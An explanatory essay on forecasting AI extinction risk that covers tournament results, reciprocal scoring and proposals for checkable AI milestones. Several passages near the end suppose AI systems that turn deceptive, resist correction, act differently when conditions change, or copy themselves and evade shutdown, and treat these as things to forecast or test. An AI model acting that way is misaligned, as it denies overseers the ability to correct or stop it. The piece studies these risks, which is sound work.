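Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Faster progress in language models explains all four results, so they aren't independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view by a factor of less than four.

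When the institute counted resolved questions on every subject, experts forecasting in their own field were only about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have been closer on AI partly because specialists expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast.

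These results give little reason to defer to either group. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, and found almost no relationship. This weakens the argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their records, and the argument that missing the Olympiad result discredits it. But the test is weak, because thirty-eight questions are too few to measure skill well, and noisy scores make any real relationship look smaller. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so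 someone unusually good at forecasting AI might not stand out.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that the tournament's organisers used to reward forecasts about 2100. Under this method, forecasters with good records are split into two teams that can't communicate, and each person is paid according to how close she comes to the other team's median. If a forecaster believes that the other team is well informed and working hard, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

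One study asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things that could be checked within a month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID cases. One group could win a prize for being close to the real outcome, another for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were almost equally accurate, and both beat the control group's. The group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of values each person gave.

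The experiment shows that people will work for such a prize. But the superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had a target tied to reality. In an extinction tournament, each team can only try to predict the other's forecasts.

A second study was closer to the extinction case. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of skilled forecasters how many American COVID deaths various policies would prevent. The teams hadn't spoken to each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the small benefit they expected from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Later studies give less support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

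They also forecast total deaths, which anyone could check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, but some 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Two independent teams can agree on which policies are best and still be badly wrong about the size of the danger.

The method's mathematical model assumes that forecasters' information is scattered evenly around the truth, so their errors cancel and the group's average is more accurate than most individual estimates. If everyone's information is biased in the same direction, the average is biased too, and the scoring rewards forecasters for sharing the mistake. The death count eventually revealed the mistake about COVID, but no outcome will reveal a mistake about extinction while anyone is alive to learn from it.

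Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster loses money if she reports something true that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This argument works less well for an unusual insight about AI that takes years to reach than it does for articles. The researchers also have to prevent laziness and collusion, and some people may report what they think biased colleagues will say. In an anonymous survey after the COVID study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though the difference was usually small.

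Narayanan and Kapoor add that reciprocal scoring may work less well each time someone uses it on extinction. The tournament's medians are now public, so the next participants can predict one another quite well by staying close to 0.38% or 3%. Their estimates might converge even if no one has learned anything about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still favour the method, and argue that it would be worth using even if it only improved forecasts for the next one to five years.

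### What forecasters can check instead

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because a forecaster can build a record on them. But milestones have problems too. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, over 1,300 people on Metaculus had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought that passing exams was little evidence of whether AI could replace workers, let alone endanger humanity. They would prefer questions about how AI changes the way people do their jobs, or how much armies spend on it, even though these are harder to define.

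The 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* proposes testing claims more closely related to the danger. Researchers can predict that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive, that models above some level of ability will resist correction, or that a model which passes its safety tests will behave differently when conditions change. They can then run experiments to check. Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, thinks people learn more from questions about middling quantities than from yes-or-no questions about rare events. For example, they would probably learn more by asking in what share of tests a model resists correction than by asking whether any model will ever escape.

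A milestone helps settle a disagreement about extinction only if the same people also disagree about the milestone. The tournament's organisers found that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions, so the results couldn't show which group was right about the long term.

Anna can work out beforehand how much a milestone would change her estimate. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% under her more worrying model and 0.1% under her less worrying one. Suppose also that the chance of independent testers finding, by the end of 2028, that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown is 60% under the first model and 10% under the second. If the testers find this, her confidence in the worrying model should rise from 50% to 86%, and her estimate of extinction from 2.55% to 4.3%. If they don't, her estimate should fall to 1.6%. She would support a measure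 with a 1% threshold either way. If the threshold were 3%, she would support it only if the testers found that ability.

The result would also give her a score for the 60% and the 10%, though not for the 5% and the 0.1%.

Forecasters can check a conditional estimate when the condition comes true and the outcome has a date. About 270 experts gave a 10% chance of an AI disaster within five years if nobody adds safeguards. They defined the disaster clearly enough, but somebody will almost certainly add some safeguards, and then nobody can score the estimate. It would be easier to check if it named particular safeguards and included a second figure for the case in which companies adopt them.

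Paul Christiano's September 2026 warning about building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" needs similar work. Anyone could list tests that a robustly aligned system should pass, then forecast whether the leading systems will pass them by the end of 2027. The results would not test his prediction about loss of control, but they would show whether the world was heading towards the condition he was worried about.

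Officials usually want to know what a policy would change. Karger and colleagues recommend asking forecasters what would happen if the government adopted it immediately, with everything else the same. This keeps forecasters from blaming a policy for the emergency that prompted it. But nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy, so part of the answer can't be checked.

Comparing the risk with and without safety work is especially hard for AI, as another reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A forecaster can estimate the danger an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI development without safety work is harder to define, because companies need their products to do what customers want. An official can still ask for forecasts of a law's early effects, such as how many companies will delay a release within a year because a system failed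 a required test. If the law's supporters predict eight delays and there are none, the official learns something about their judgment well before anyone can say whether the law made extinction less likely.
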